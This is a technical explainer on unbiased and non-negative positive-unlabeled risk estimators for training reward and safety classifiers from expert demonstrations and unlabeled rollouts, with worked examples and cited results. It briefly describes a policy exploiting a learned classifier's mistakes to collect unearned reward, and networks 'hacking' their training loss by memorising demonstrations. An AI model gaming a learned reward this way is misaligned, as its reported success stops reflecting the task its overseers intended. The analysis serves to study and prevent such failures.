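# Unbiased and non-negative positive-unlabeled risk estimators for learned reward and safety classifiers

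## Learning a reward from expert examples and unlabeled rollouts

Positive-unlabeled learning trains a program to separate two classes using labeled examples of one class and a set of unlabeled examples. Medical records are a common case. Bekker and Davis (2018) point out in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that a record usually lists the diseases a patient has but not the ones the patient doesn't have. A missing diagnosis may therefore mean that the patient is healthy or that the patient never saw a doctor.

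A person demonstrates a task to a robot or simulated agent a few dozen times, the agent attempts it for millions of steps, and nobody labels which attempts succeeded. Engineers use this data to train classifiers that decide when an agent earns a reward or whether an action is safe. Training a classifier means minimizing an estimate of its error, which usually requires labelled examples of both classes. The unbiased and non-negative estimators don't need labelled failures, but they go wrong in different ways.

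### How a classifier becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy π, a rule that chooses an action based on the current state, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles. The policy is usually a neural network. A rollout is the sequence of states the agent visits in one run of the policy. The agent receives numerical rewards during the run, and training shifts π towards actions that bring more reward.

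It is hard to write a reward formula over raw pixels for a condition such as "the memory module sits in its slot". *SERL* (2024), which describes a software suite for robotic reinforcement learning, gives this as a reason to use a classifier instead. A reward classifier scores how likely a state or trajectory is to be a success, and that score is used as the reward. Its raw output g(s), called the decision function, is positive for "success" and negative for "failure". The sigmoid function turns g(s) into a probability, D(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(s))).

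Methods differ in how they convert the probability to a reward. *SERL* uses the logarithm of the probability. *PAKT* (2026), which covers four robot assembly tasks, sets the reward to 1 when the probability exceeds 0.85 and to 0 otherwise.

The best-known design trains the classifier and the policy against each other. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave the method its name, usually shortened to GAIL, and it repeats three steps:

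1. Run the current policy and collect its rollouts.
2. Update a classifier, the discriminator, so that it better separates the expert's behaviour from the agent's.
3. Update the policy so that the discriminator scores its behaviour as more expert-like.

Ho and Ermon gave the agent the label 1 and the expert the label 0, and their discriminator scored pairs of states and actions. The convention here is the reverse one of Xu and Denil, in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, a paper from the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning: the expert gets 1, the agent gets 0, and D looks at states alone. The discriminator then maximises

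$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s))],$$

where each 𝔼 is an average over the states that the expert or the policy visits. The agent's reward is −log(1−D(s)). At D = 0.1 that comes to 0.11, at D = 0.5 to 0.69, and at D = 0.9 to 2.30.

These labels always correctly record who produced a state, which suits Ho and Ermon's goal for GAIL: a policy whose visits to states and actions match the expert's so closely that no discriminator can tell the two apart. On the harder simulated-body tasks in their paper, the trained policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. The labels cause problems when D is used to measure success, because a state the agent produced isn't necessarily a failure.

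### Why nobody has the failures

An operator can label failures by hand. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person steers the robot through the task and clicks a button when it succeeds. Images with a click get the label 1, and the rest get 0. The zeros are reliable because the person was watching, but they cover only the states the person steered the robot into, and the policy will later reach others.

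A policy that maximises a learned reward can reach states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. *SERL* describes one defence, a method called VICE, which adds every state the policy visits to the training set with a failure label and updates the classifier after each iteration. Labelling all rollouts as failures keeps the policy from exploiting the classifier's mistakes and needs no human labour.

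*EvoHIL* (2026) still treats unlabeled states as negatives. It trains a robot's success classifier using only a person's confirmations of success, and a state without a confirmation keeps the label 0 even when the classifier has just rewarded it. This prevents the classifier's confident errors from becoming positive training examples. *EvoHIL* also acknowledges that an absent or delayed confirmation "does not prove failure".

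An engineer usually has two collections of very different size. The expert set holds the labelled positive examples, usually states from demonstrations, which are assumed to be successes. Xu and Denil used 50 demonstrations for a walking task and a lifting task, and 200 for stacking blocks. The rollout buffer holds the agent's stored experience, which grows over millions of steps. It contains both successes and failures, but nobody has labelled which states are which.

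The share of successes in the buffer is the class prior, written η. (Kiryo and colleagues, who devised the non-negative estimator, write π_p for it, and Bekker and Davis write α. Here π always means the policy.) At the start of training the agent nearly always fails, so η is close to 0, and it rises as the policy improves. Labeling every rollout a failure is therefore almost correct at first but becomes steadily less accurate as training proceeds.

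### One small count

Suppose an expert set has 4 states and a rollout buffer has 10, with η = 0.4. The buffer contains 4 successes and 6 failures, but the person training the classifier cannot see which are which. We label all 10 as failures and compare two classifiers.

The first classifier correctly marks the 4 expert states and the 4 successful rollout states as successes, and the other 6 rollout states as failures. Scored against the labels, it makes 4 mistakes, because the labels count every rollout state as a failure. The second classifier marks the 4 expert states as successes and all 10 rollout states as failures. It matches every label but is wrong about the 4 successful rollout states. Training on these labels therefore favors the second classifier, which gives successful rollouts the same near-zero reward as failed ones.

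Training can only reach the second classifier if something distinguishes the expert's successes from the agent's. Camera images usually contain such differences, such as lighting, a background object or a habit of the demonstrator. If nothing distinguishes them, D must take a single value on all successes. GAIL averages the expert set and the buffer separately, so success states have a total weight of 1 from the experts and η from the rollouts. The best single value maximises log D + η log(1−D), which gives D = 1/(1+η) and a reward of log(1 + 1/η).

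| Share of successes in the buffer (η) | D on a success | Reward for a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The same success receives a lower reward as the agent gets better at producing it. Failures score near 0 throughout, so successes still rank above them. Bekker and Davis list this preserved ranking as a known property of classifiers that treat unlabeled examples as negative, provided that the labelled positives are representative. A fixed cut-off on the reward makes the problem worse. With a cut-off at 0.85, a classifier trained this way would stop rewarding successes once η passed about 0.18.

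Once the agent's successes resemble the expert's in everything relevant to the task, a flexible network can lower its training loss further only by using irrelevant features. Xu and Denil identify this as the cause of overfitting in GAIL. According to *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025), treating unlabeled examples as negative creates a systematic bias that penalises the positives among them.

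The damage can be large. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured it in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". They compared ordinary GAIL with a version that used the environment's success signal to remove the agent's successful episodes from the examples treated as failures. The agent never received that signal as a reward. The table gives success rates for two of their tasks, averaged over three runs.

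| Task and number of demonstrations | Ordinary GAIL | Successful episodes deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object, about 2,000 | 52.3% | 99.5% |
| Go to an object, 125,000 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Put one object next to another, about 3,900 | 26.9% | 66.7% |
| Put one object next to another, 250,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% |

The false labels lowered the success rate by a point or two when demonstrations were plentiful, but by nearly half on the easier task when there were few. In that case, ordinary GAIL did worse than simply copying the expert's actions (67.3%). Deleting the successes can only diagnose the problem, because it requires the missing labels.

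Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, saw the same problem develop during training. Their agent moved blocks around a grid and received a reward of 1 whenever D exceeded 0.5. To avoid treating real successes as failures, they discarded the states in the buffer with the highest D and used the rest as negative examples. Keeping only the lowest-scoring quarter worked best. When they kept more, the agent learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps, which is consistent with successes gradually accumulating in the buffer.

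Xu and Denil instead responded to the same observation by leaving the rollouts unlabeled and treating the buffer as a mixture of successes and failures. The discriminator then separates success from failure rather than expert from agent. To train it, they needed a way to measure a classifier's error using only expert examples and unlabeled rollouts.

### Risk and its two parts

A loss ℓ(g(s), y) is the penalty for an output g(s) when the truth is y, with y = +1 for a success and y = −1 for a failure. The zero-one loss charges 1 for a wrong sign and 0 for a right one. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, use it to evaluate classifiers. Because it gives gradient methods nothing to follow, training uses a smooth substitute. Two matter here:

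- The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−y·g(s))). It equals −log D(s) on a success and −log(1−D(s)) on a failure, and it has no upper limit.
- The sigmoid loss is 1/(1 + e^(y·g(s))), which always lies between 0 and 1.

The discriminator in GAIL is trained with the logistic loss. GAIL's reward, −log(1−D(s)), equals the loss the discriminator would have at s if s were labeled a failure.

The risk R(g) is the expected loss of the classifier on the true mixture of successes and failures. The empirical risk is an estimate of it from data. Since every state is either a success or a failure, the risk splits in two:

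$$R(g) = \eta\, R_p^+(g) + (1-\eta)\, R_n^-(g).$$

Here $R_p^+(g)$ is the average loss on successes with their correct label, +1, and $R_n^-(g)$ is the average loss on failures with their correct label, −1. In the small example, a classifier that gets 1 of the 4 successful rollouts and 2 of the 6 failed ones wrong has a zero-one risk of 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 2/6 = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which matches the direct count of 3 mistakes in 10. Both parts are averages of non-negative losses, so neither can be negative.

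Kiryo and colleagues work in the two-sample setting, in which the expert states are a random sample from the successes, with density p_p(s), and the rollout states are an independent random sample from the mixture p(s) = η p_p(s) + (1−η) p_n(s), where p_n(s) is the density of failures. This setting makes the strong assumption that the expert examples represent all successes, including the ones the agent reaches in its own way. Bekker and Davis call this assumption "selected completely at random". A demonstrator who always grips the object from the left violates it.

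The independence of the two samples also matters for η, the share of successes in the buffer. If a person confirms some of the buffer's successes and moves them into the expert set, successes make up a smaller share of what remains. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this smaller share as (1−c)η/(1−cη), where c is the fraction of successes confirmed. With η = 0.4 and half of the successes confirmed, it is 0.25. Continuing to use 0.4 in a formula built for two independent samples would give a biased estimate of the risk.

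Ordinary supervised classification, or positive-negative (PN) learning, estimates the risk by averaging the loss separately over labelled successes and labelled failures, then adding the two averages with weights η and 1−η. The 4 expert states give a rough estimate of the first average. The second can't be computed because no failures are labelled. Of the 10 rollout states, 6 are failures, but we don't know which.

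## The unbiased estimator

We can estimate the average loss on failures without knowing which rollouts are failures, as long as we know the total loss over all rollouts and how much of it comes from successes. We compute the total from the buffer and estimate the successes' part from the expert set.

### Subtracting the successes

Suppose we treat every rollout state as a failure and average the loss ℓ(g(s), −1) over the buffer. Write $R_u^-(g)$ for the expected value of that average. A rollout state is a success with probability η and a failure with probability 1−η, so

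$$R_u^-(g) = \eta\, R_p^-(g) + (1-\eta)\, R_n^-(g).$$

Here $R_p^-(g)$ is the average loss on successes when they carry the wrong label, −1. Moving it to the other side gives

$$(1-\eta)\, R_n^-(g) = R_u^-(g) - \eta\, R_p^-(g).$$

The left side is the weighted loss on failures, the part of the risk that we couldn't compute. The right side, the negative-class term, needs only rollouts and successes. Substituting it into the risk gives

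$$R(g) = \eta\, R_p^+(g) - \eta\, R_p^-(g) + R_u^-(g).$$

The unbiased estimator, uPU, replaces each of these expectations with an average over the data:

$$\widehat{R}_{\text{uPU}}(g) = \frac{\eta}{n_p}\sum_{i=1}^{n_p} \ell(g(s_i),+1) \;-\; \frac{\eta}{n_p}\sum_{i=1}^{n_p} \ell(g(s_i),-1) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{j=1}^{n_u} \ell(g(s_j'),-1),$$

where the $s_i$ are the $n_p$ expert states and the $s_j'$ are the $n_u$ rollout states.

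The $\ell(g(s_i),+1)$ sum is the ordinary loss on successes, and it falls as the classifier scores expert states higher. The sum over rollouts falls as the classifier scores rollouts lower, which is right for the failures in the buffer but wrong for the successes. The sum with the minus sign corrects this error. It is also taken over the expert states, which here stand in for the unlabeled successes in the buffer, and it subtracts the loss that the rollout sum wrongly includes for those successes.

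In the small example, with 4 expert states, 10 rollout states and η = 0.4, take a classifier that marks 3 of the experts and 5 of the rollouts as successes. Under the zero-one loss, the average loss on experts is 0.25 with the label +1 and 0.75 with the label −1. The average loss of calling all rollouts failures is 0.5. The estimate is

$$0.4 \times 0.25 - 0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.3.$$

This agrees with the direct count in the previous section, where the classifier marked 5 of the 10 rollouts as successes, 3 correctly and 2 by mistake. The negative-class term is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is the fraction of rollouts that are failures marked as successes. The estimate uses no labels from the buffer.

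The match is exact because the classifier happens to recognise three quarters of the experts and three quarters of the successful rollouts. In a real sample the two fractions would differ somewhat.

### The 2014 version and its condition on the loss

Researchers had trained classifiers on positive and unlabeled data for years before this formula existed. The biased support vector machine, introduced in 2003, gave errors on labeled positives one weight and errors on unlabeled examples another. Niu (2017), in the talk *Recent Advances on Positive-Unlabeled (PU) Learning*, points out that users had to guess or search for both weights and had no guarantee about the result.

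Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama derived the correct weights in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014). They began with misclassification rates. Let $R_1$ be the share of successes that a classifier misses and $R_X$ the share of rollouts that it marks as successes. Then

$$R = 2\eta R_1 + R_X - \eta.$$

For the classifier above, the estimate is 2 × 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.3, as before. Training can ignore the final −η because it is constant. The rest is an ordinary classification problem, experts against rollouts, with a weight of 2η on the experts. In the example, missing one expert state adds 0.2 to the estimate and marking one rollout as a success adds 0.1. Any program that accepts class weights can minimise this weighted loss. Equal weights on the two averages, as in GAIL, would be right for such a loss only at η = 0.5.

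The shortcut works because a classifier that misses a quarter of the successes must accept the other three quarters. In terms of the loss,

$$\ell(t,+1) + \ell(t,-1) = 1 \quad \text{for every output } t.$$

Kiryo and colleagues call $\ell(t) + \ell(-t) = 1$ the symmetric condition. When it holds, $R_p^-$ equals $1 - R_p^+$, so the two expert terms merge into one. The zero-one and sigmoid losses both satisfy it, the latter because $1/(1+e^t)$ and $1/(1+e^{-t})$ add up to 1.

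The hinge loss, the usual choice for support vector machines, doesn't have a constant sum over the two labels. In the scaling of du Plessis and colleagues, it is ½ max(0, 1−yt). Its values for the two labels add up to 1 when t lies between −1 and 1, and to (1+|t|)/2 outside that range. At t = 3, the sum is 2. Using the hinge loss in the 2014 formula therefore adds a penalty, proportional to η, on successes that the classifier scores confidently, even when it scores them correctly. A classifier that separates the two classes perfectly may then fail to minimise the objective.

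To measure how much this hurts accuracy, du Plessis and colleagues trained classifiers to separate handwritten zeros, the positives, from other digits. They compared the hinge loss with the ramp loss, a version of the hinge loss that levels off at 1 and satisfies the symmetric condition. These are the error rates for zeros against threes.

| Share of positives in the unlabeled set | Ramp loss | Hinge loss |
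|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.49% | 5.52% |
| 0.6 | 5.02% | 8.52% |
| 0.8 | 4.06% | 16.51% |
| 0.9 | 2.89% | 9.92% |

The error of almost 10% in the last row is what a classifier gets by labeling every image positive when a tenth are negative. The problem was less severe for some pairs of digits. For zeros against ones, the hinge loss was slightly better at shares between 0.4 and 0.8, but it failed in the same way at 0.9.

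The symmetric condition rules out convex losses. A convex function never bends downwards, so any local minimum is also a global one, which makes training much easier. Suppose ℓ(t,+1) and ℓ(t,−1) were both convex and added up to 1. Each would equal 1 minus a convex function, so it could never bend upwards either and would have to be a straight line. Because the loss is never negative, that line would have to be flat, and its zero gradient would make it useless for training.

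Du Plessis and colleagues concluded in 2014 that a non-convex loss was essential. They also noted that one could compute the extra penalty and subtract it. Subtracting it gives exactly the three-term estimator derived above.

### The 2015 version

A year later, the same three researchers published the general form in *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), which uses different losses for positive and unlabeled examples. A rollout contributes ℓ(t,−1), and an expert state contributes the difference ℓ(t,+1) − ℓ(t,−1), which Sakai, du Plessis and colleagues (2016) call the composite loss in *Semi-Supervised Classification Based on Classification from Positive and Unlabeled Data*. The derivation doesn't require ℓ(t,+1) and ℓ(t,−1) to add up to 1, so this estimator is unbiased for any of the usual losses, including the hinge loss.

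Convexity requires a separate condition. The minus sign can turn a convex loss into a non-convex objective, because subtracting a convex function adds a downward bend. The objective stays convex if the loss for each label is convex and

$$\ell(t,+1) - \ell(t,-1) = -t.$$

Kiryo and colleagues call this the linear-odd condition. Under it, the expert part of the estimate becomes −η times the average output on expert states, which is linear in g. They report that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient for losses that depend only on the product y·t, as all the losses here do. This is because swapping t for −t reverses the sign of the composite loss, so any upward bend on one side of zero is matched by a downward bend on the other, and only a straight line has neither.

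For the logistic loss, log(1+e^(−t)) − log(1+e^t) = −t. For the squared loss scaled as (1−yt)²/4, the difference (1−t)²/4 − (1+t)²/4 is also −t. The hinge loss again does not satisfy this identity, so the 2015 paper replaces it with the double hinge loss, max(0, (1−yt)/2, −yt).

| Loss | Values for the two labels add up to 1 | Their difference is −t | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | yes | no | 1 |
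| Sigmoid | yes | no | 1 |
| Ramp | yes | no | 1 |
| Logistic | no | yes | none |
| Squared | no | yes | none |
| Double hinge | no | yes | none |
| Hinge | no | no | none |

With a loss that meets the linear-odd condition, the estimator is convex in the classifier's output g. It is convex in the parameters only if g is linear in them, as in a weighted sum of fixed features, and an optimiser can then find the global minimum. With a deep network the problem is non-convex for any loss, so Kiryo and colleagues see no advantage in the linear-odd losses there and use the sigmoid loss. Its gradient is never exactly zero, whereas the ramp loss is flat wherever |t| exceeds 1.

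Reward classifiers often use the logistic loss anyway, because GAIL's discriminator does. *Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2018) puts this loss into the unbiased estimator. Written with D, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s)] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D(s))] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s))].$$

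GAIL's objective has no middle term and gives the expert's log D a weight of 1. The middle term fixes the problem from the previous section, where a success earned less reward as the agent got better at producing it. Suppose again that the expert's and agent's successes are indistinguishable, so D takes the same value on all of them. The middle term then cancels the successes' share of the last term, leaving −η log D. This is minimized at D = 1 for every η, whereas GAIL's optimum is D = 1/(1+η). The result assumes the true averages and the correct η, which rises during training.

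Later work still starts from this derivation. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) begins with the same estimator and its weight of 2η, then develops an alternative for data with few positives.

### What "unbiased" means

An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value. For example, the classifier with a risk of 0.3 misses a quarter of all successes. We keep the 10 rollouts, 5 of them marked as successes, and repeatedly draw a new expert set of 4 states.

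| Experts marked as successes | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 31.6% | 0.1 |
| 3 of 4 | 42.2% | 0.3 |
| 2 of 4 | 21.1% | 0.5 |
| 1 of 4 | 4.7% | 0.7 |
| 0 of 4 | 0.4% | 0.9 |

The probability-weighted average of the estimates is 0.3, but more than half of the expert sets give a wrong value, and nearly a third give 0.1. Unbiasedness is a property of the average and doesn't limit the error of any single estimate. The estimator is also consistent, so for a fixed classifier the estimate approaches the true risk as both samples grow.

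The estimate is correct on average only if the assumptions behind the derivation hold. Suppose the demonstrator shows only easy successes and the classifier recognises all of them. The subtracted term is then too large, and the estimate is 0 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 for a classifier whose risk on the buffer is 0.3. Collecting more easy demonstrations wouldn't correct this error.

A wrong η also biases the estimate. Du Plessis and colleagues analysed the use of a guess η̂ in the 2014 formula. The true risk weights the miss rate for successes by η and the error rate for failures by 1−η. Using the guess changes the weight on successes to 2η̂ − η and leaves the other unchanged. If η is 0.4 and the guess is 0.2, the weight on successes is zero, so a classifier that rejects everything minimises the objective.

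Small errors in η matter less when most rollouts are successes. If the guess is 0.1 too low, training proceeds as if a true success share of 0.9 were 0.875, but as if a true share of 0.4 were 0.25. η therefore needs to be most accurate at the start of training, when the agent has few successes in its buffer.

Even with the right η and representative experts, the estimate is correct on average only for a classifier fixed before the data is drawn. Testing meets this condition, so an engineer can train a reward classifier, then collect fresh expert states and rollouts and estimate the classifier's error rate with the zero-one loss, without labelled failures.

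Training doesn't meet this condition, because it uses the data to choose the classifier. For example, suppose ten classifiers each have a risk of 0.3 and mark half of the rollouts as successes, but make independent mistakes on successes. For about 98% of expert sets, at least one of the ten gets all 4 expert states right and receives an estimate of 0.1. So although each classifier's estimate is unbiased, the lowest of the ten is biased. It averages about 0.10, while the chosen classifier's risk is still 0.3.

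A neural network offers far more than ten candidates, and gradient descent searches among them for a low estimate. *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning* (Niu, du Plessis and colleagues, 2016) shows that the estimator is unbiased for a given g, then uses a separate argument to bound the error of the minimiser. The bound depends on the Rademacher complexity of the available functions, which measures how well they can fit random labels. For a simple linear model, this complexity shrinks as the data grow, and the bound is informative. Kiryo and colleagues note that the complexity need not shrink for a class flexible enough to contain every bounded function. The bound then guarantees nothing, and the training estimate can fall below zero.

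## Why a flexible network drives the estimate below zero

The subtraction in the unbiased estimator works as long as the classifier scores the expert's successes and the agent's successes alike. If a flexible network learns to score them differently, the estimator can subtract a loss that the rollout average does not include, and the estimate can fall below zero even though the true risk is never negative.

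### The logistic loss has no floor

With the logistic loss, the two expert sums in the estimator merge into one linear term:

$$\widehat{R}_{\text{uPU}}(g) = -\frac{\eta}{n_p}\sum_{i=1}^{n_p} g(s_i) + \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{j=1}^{n_u} \ln\left(1+e^{g(s_j')}\right).$$

The first term falls by η whenever the average output on expert states rises by 1, however high it already is. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, the loss on an expert state is ln(1+e^(−g)), which flattens out once g is large, so raising g further barely reduces the loss.

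Only the second term can limit how high the expert outputs rise. If the agent's successes look like the expert's, their outputs rise too, and each success adds almost 1 to the rollout sum for every unit that g rises. In the true mixture, successes make up a share η of the rollouts, which is just enough to cancel the fall in the first term. But in a finite sample of camera images, no rollout state is identical to an expert state, so a flexible network can raise its outputs on the expert states while lowering them on the rollout states.

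Take a network that outputs a on every training expert state and −a on everything else. Its estimate is −ηa + ln(1+e^(−a)). On new data it also outputs −a for successes, so its true risk is ηa + ln(1+e^(−a)). The two formulas differ only in the sign of ηa. With η = 0.4:

| a | Estimate | Negative-class term | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.69 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −0.72 | 0.93 |
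| 5 | −1.99 | −2.00 | 2.01 |
| 10 | −4.00 | −4.00 | 4.00 |

The network doesn't have to separate the two sets perfectly. Its last layer can multiply every output by a constant c, and for large c the estimate is close to

$$c\left[\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{j}\max(0, g(s_j')) - \frac{\eta}{n_p}\sum_{i} g(s_i)\right].$$

If the bracket is negative, the estimate falls without limit as c grows. In the small example with 4 expert states and 10 rollouts, a classifier that outputs +1 or −1 and gets everything right has a bracket of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. If it rejects one of the 4 successful rollouts, the bracket becomes 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the estimate falls by 0.1 for each unit increase in c.

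A network can also drive the estimate below zero by memorising a single expert state. *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) makes this point about a related loss, used to estimate the ratio of two probability densities. That loss goes to minus infinity if the output grows at a single training point. In the small example, each expert state has a weight of 0.4/4 = 0.1, so raising the output on one of them by 10 lowers the estimate by 1.

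### The sigmoid loss has a floor of −η

With the sigmoid loss, the estimate takes the 2014 form, $2\eta \widehat{R}_p^+(g) + \widehat{R}_u^-(g) - \eta$. Neither average can be negative, so the estimate can't fall below −η. It approaches −η when the network accepts every expert state and rejects every rollout.

The classifier at the floor is the memorising classifier, which calls exactly the training expert examples positive and everything else negative. In the small example, its estimate under the zero-one loss is

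$$0.4 \times 0 - 0.4 \times 1 + 0 = -0.4.$$

Its true risk is 0.4, because it rejects every new success. On new data it is no better than a classifier that rejects everything.

| Classifier | Estimate | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gets every state right | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects every state | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Memorises the 4 expert states | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The estimate falls at every step from the first classifier to the third. Each successful rollout that the classifier starts to reject lowers the estimate by 0.1 and raises the error rate on the buffer by 0.1.

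A floor therefore prevents the estimate from diverging but doesn't prevent memorising. Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, found the same problem when training networks to estimate density ratios and named it "train-loss hacking". When they capped the network's output, it tended towards the cap on the training points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the training loss fell faster with the capped and uncapped methods than with a corrected one, but the test scores of the capped and uncapped methods either dropped or failed to improve.

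### Even and odd digits

Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the failure on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Even digits were the positive class, which made η about 0.5. They computed the unbiased estimate from 100 labelled even digits and the other 59,900 images without labels. For comparison, PN learning used 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd ones. Both methods used the sigmoid loss.

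The experiment used a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, and a multilayer perceptron, which first passes the pixels through a layer of 100 hidden units. That layer gives the perceptron about 500 times as many parameters as there were labelled images for PN learning.

With the perceptron, the training risk fell under both PN learning and uPU, but it fell faster under uPU and became negative. On test images, the risk of PN learning decreased throughout. The risk of uPU started lower than that of PN learning but ended higher.

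The early lead shows that the unlabeled images helped. The weights may explain the later loss of that lead. Each labelled image has a weight of about 0.5/100 in the estimate, roughly 300 times that of an unlabeled one, so memorising the labelled images lowers the estimate substantially. Training also lowers the outputs on all 59,900 unlabeled images, about half of which are even digits, so the network has tens of thousands of examples from which to learn that even digits are negative. PN learning can memorise its 150 images too, but its training risk cannot go below zero and none of its labels are wrong.

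The linear model did not have this problem. It gave identical results under uPU and the non-negative estimator, which differs from uPU only when the negative-class term falls below zero. It also did better with uPU than with PN learning. Niu and colleagues' theory predicts this when η/√n_p + 1/√n_u is smaller than (1−η)/√n_n, where n_n is the number of labelled negatives. Here the left side is about 0.054 and the right side is about 0.071.

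A linear model has too few parameters to single out the 100 labeled even digits among 60,000 images. Any weights that raise the output on the labeled even digits also raise it on the unlabeled ones, which increases the rollout term. Kato and Teshima describe the same trade-off for inflexible models of density ratios.

### Whether the subtraction is to blame

Kiryo and colleagues call the negative term only "a potential reason" for the overfitting, since one experiment can't rule out other causes. *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same pattern in a more general setting, with two unlabeled sets, 60% and 40% positive, and an unbiased estimator with two subtracted terms. Their formula becomes uPU if the first set contains only positives and the second has a share η of positives.

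The experiments used a linear model and a five-layer perceptron on MNIST, and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each with the sigmoid and the logistic loss. Every deep network overfitted and reached a negative training risk, but the linear model did neither. Each set held 30,000 images, so a large sample alone doesn't keep a deep network from overfitting. Dropout and weight decay, the usual remedies, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

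The timing of overfitting is also consistent with this explanation. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) studies labels that name a class an example does *not* belong to. Its unbiased estimator also contains subtractions, and overfitting often began almost as soon as the training loss turned negative. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) still reports overfitting in deep networks trained with unbiased estimators of this kind.

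This evidence is correlational, and flexible networks might overfit for some other reason and produce negative estimates along the way. Varying the size of the subtraction would be a stronger test. Su, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to doing this in *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*. For each image, they drew m of the 10 possible labels at random and told the learner only whether the true label was among them. Their unbiased estimator multiplies the average loss on the "yes" images by m and subtracts m−1 times the average loss on the "no" images. The table gives test accuracy on photographs of house numbers. The last column is for a version of the estimator that replaces a negative total with its absolute value.

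| Labels in the question (m) | Weight of the subtracted average | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 85.9% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 70.1% | 90.6% |
| 7 | 6 | 40.1% | 88.6% |

Changing m also changes how much information the answers contain, but the corrected version used the same answers and lost less than 3 points. Most of the 46-point drop must therefore come from what happens once the estimate is negative. The loss in these runs was bounded, so here too a floor didn't prevent the uncorrected estimator from failing. Su and colleagues attribute the negative values to subtracting one separately estimated average from another, which uPU also does.

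### What the agent receives

A reward classifier that memorises its training data can leave the agent with no reason to prefer success. With the memorising network from the first table at a = 5 and GAIL's reward, −log(1−D(s)), a training demonstration would earn 5.01 per state. Every state the agent reaches would earn 0.007, whether the agent has succeeded or failed. The agent never receives the higher reward because the classifier scores the agent's own states, not the demonstrations. A reward with a cut-off at 0.85 would be 0 in every state the agent reaches.

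Xu and Denil describe the same outcome for GAIL's ordinary discriminator, which can separate agent from expert so easily that the reward is low regardless of the input. Without a correction, a flexible network trained with uPU can have the same problem, because the uPU estimate is also lowest when the classifier accepts the demonstrations and rejects the rollouts.

The average score on training demonstrations is high whether or not the network has learned a shortcut, so it can't be used to detect one. Held-out demonstrations can help detect memorisation of particular images, but not reliance on a feature that all demonstrations share, such as the lighting on the day of recording. A network that relies on such a feature also gives high scores to held-out demonstrations from the same day.

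| What the network has learned | Training demonstrations | Held-out demonstrations | Agent's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To recognise success | high | high | high |
| The particular training images | high | low | low |
| A shared feature of the recordings | high | high | low |

Telling the last case from the first requires some of the agent's own successes, which a person has to confirm by watching. A few dozen would be enough to notice if their scores are near zero.

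### The number to monitor

Engineers usually watch the total training loss, which is η times the loss on experts plus the negative-class term. The first part can keep the total positive after the second has turned negative. At a = 0.75 in the first table, the estimate has fallen from 0.69 to 0.09, which looks like good progress on a training curve. But the negative-class term is already −0.07, and the true risk has hardly moved. The total turns negative only at about a = 0.87, when the loss on experts has become too small to offset the negative-class term.

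With the sigmoid loss, the total may never turn negative if a program leaves out the constant −η. The memorising classifier then has a loss of 0, which looks like a perfect fit.

The negative-class term doesn't have these problems. *PUe* (2026) restates that this term estimates (1−η) times the loss on failures and so should never be negative. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018) extends this reasoning to many classes by splitting the training risk into one term per class. It requires each term to be non-negative, because a positive term for one class can offset a negative term for another in the total.

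The term is easiest to interpret under the zero-one loss, even if training uses a different loss. It then equals the share of rollouts classified as successes minus η times the share of expert states classified as successes. A classifier that memorises the training data labels every expert state and no rollout as a success, so the term falls to −η.

A small negative value can be harmless. If the true share of successes is 0.4, about 38% of random buffers of 10 states contain 3 successes or fewer, and in those buffers even a perfect classifier has a negative term. With 10,000 independent states, the share of successes in the buffer would typically differ from 0.4 by only about 0.005.

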